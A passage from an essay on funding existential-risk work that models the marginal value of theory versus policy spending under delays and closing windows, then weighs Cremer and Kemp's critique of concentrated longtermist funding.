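With 10 units to spend, the best split is 3 for theory and 7 for policy, which gives a value of 5.4. If funders have instead put 1 unit into theory and 9 into policy, the value is 4.7. From there, a small increase in theory funding raises the value at a rate of 0.3 ÷ 1 = 30% of its current level per unit, compared with 0.7 ÷ 9 = 7.8% for policy, so the extra theory is worth about 3.9 times as much. For a whole extra unit, the ratio falls to about 3.0 because the benefit shrinks as theory gets less scarce. Theory can therefore be the better use of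 the next dollar even when policy is more important overall.

This calculation assumes that theory and policy work both produce benefits immediately. Suppose instead that new theory takes ten years to become useful, and that each year there is a 10% risk that the opportunity to act will end permanently. The chance that the opportunity still exists after ten years is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the ratio of theory's benefit to policy's falls from 3.9 to about 1.3. At a yearly risk of 20%, only 11% of theory's expected benefit remains and the ratio is about 0.4, so policy is the better choice. The two are equal at a yearly risk of about 12.6%.

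The result also depends on the powers, as this table shows for the same split of 1 and 9.

| Power on theory (and on policy) | No risk of closing | 10% a year | 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (and 0.9) | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 (and 0.7) | 3.9 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 (and 0.5) | 9.0 | 3.1 | 0.97 |

How funding is already split between theory and policy matters just as much. The example assumes that theory is scarce, but the head of CeSIA and Dickens think advocates are. If three quarters of the money already went to theory, an extra dollar for theory would be worth only a seventh as much as an extra dollar for policy, even with no delay. The estimates of three researchers per advocate do not quite establish that split, since most of those researchers study policy and do not write background theory. A funder should therefore count who is already working on a particular risk before using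 any general rule about theory and policy.

The delay could also be shorter or longer than ten years. Bostrom's term took twenty years to reach an American statute, and a 10% yearly risk over that period would reduce the ratio to about 0.5. The scientists who studied mirror life were briefing governments within three years of Esvelt's visit to Relman, and at the same yearly risk that delay would leave the ratio at 2.8. Policy work takes time too. If it paid off after three years and theory after ten, the gap would be only seven years, and at a 20% yearly risk the ratio would be 0.8 instead of 0.4. Theorists can therefore remove much of their disadvantage by writing for a decision that is already approaching.

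The risk that the window for action will close is the hardest number to estimate. Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* describes how quickly official interest can fade. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023. By early 2025 the same series had become the "AI Action Summit", where US Vice President JD Vance said he was not there to talk about AI safety. But by autumn 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents broke into companies' systems, members of Congress and of Parliament were proposing bans on superintelligence. This suggests that political interest can return, in which case the example undervalues theory by treating every closure as permanent. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years will reply that its arrival would close the window permanently, and that this could happen before any new theory was ready.

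The formula makes two further assumptions that favour theory. It assumes that more theory always brings more benefit, whereas the CeSIA essay argues that governments already know enough to act on some risks. It also assumes that all theory is useful, although most philosophy papers never influence a decision. Another assumption, that all policy work helps, favours policy. If a fifth of policy work were harmful, and did as much harm as the same amount of helpful work does good, the net benefit of policy spending would be 60% of what the formula assumes.

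### When a few funders shape a field

All these methods assume a donor choosing among existing organisations. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) focuses more on how donors influence which organisations and ideas exist. Carla Zoe Cremer, who worked at FHI, and Luke Kemp, who worked at CSER, argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk. This approach combines the hope that technology will let people become better than human, the view that more happy lives make the world better, and the strongest form of longtermism. Few people hold all three beliefs, but Cremer and Kemp think these beliefs appeal to the field's main funders, citing the writings of Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky as an example.

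They also show how few those funders were. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given $196 million to work on AI risk, $99 million to biosecurity and $37 million to other global catastrophic risks, though not all of it concerned existential risk. Much of the remaining money they list came from Tallinn, Elon Musk and the cryptocurrency billionaire Vitalik Buterin. A later version, *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), adds that rich backers often also hold advisory posts, and that most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area.

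These critics think the field relies too much on guessed probabilities and too little on what disaster researchers know about why some societies cope with shocks better than others. They also worry that fear of extinction could lead governments to take emergency powers and never give them back. As an example, they cite a 2019 paper in which Bostrom discussed constant worldwide surveillance as a defence against technologies that could let anyone destroy civilisation. They want the field to include a wider range of researchers, and assemblies of ordinary citizens to judge its proposals.

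The evidence for concentration is strong, but the evidence that it distorted the research is weaker. Cremer and Kemp show that funders and prominent researchers hold similar views, but this could be because funders picked researchers who agreed with them or because researchers persuaded the funders. Two institutes that depended on these donors employed Cremer and Kemp, and GPI employed Thorstad, whose calculations undermined a main reason for funding GPI. These cases show that donors tolerated some criticism, but we can't infer from them how many critics never applied for a job.

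Some of the complaint is also out of date. In 2021 Cremer and Kemp asked why the field so rarely considered stopping dangerous technologies. Since then, MIRI and ControlAI have campaigned to ban superintelligence, and Open Philanthropy has helped scientists abandon mirror life. A donor can also support this work without accepting any of the three beliefs, because Shulman and Thornley's case for government spending counts only people alive today.

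Another reply is that other funders narrow research too, as Sandberg and FHI's other early staff found when they depended on academic grants. Public research councils answer to more people than a billionaire does, but few of them would have paid for a book about superintelligence in 2009. This is a good argument for having philanthropists in the field but a poor one for having only a few of them, since an institute that can apply to several kinds of funder can escape the prejudices of each.

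Concentrated funding also affects what kind of organisation can survive. Dickens complains that Open Philanthropy preferred respectable groups that played down extinction and would not oppose AI companies, which is nearly the opposite of Cremer and Kemp's complaint. If one funder provides most of the money and is cautious about lobbying, the whole field becomes cautious too, even if each decision was reasonable at the time.

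*Stop Donating to AI Safety Research* expects Anthropic's planned public share sale to bring in a great deal of new donor money, presumably from staff and early investors who want to give away some of their gains. These many new donors would add little variety, because they would share an employer, a social circle and a financial interest in how governments regulate AI. METR already refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies for this reason. Large funders could add more variety by letting people who disagree with them, such as disaster researchers or critics of longtermism, choose who receives a fixed share of their grants.
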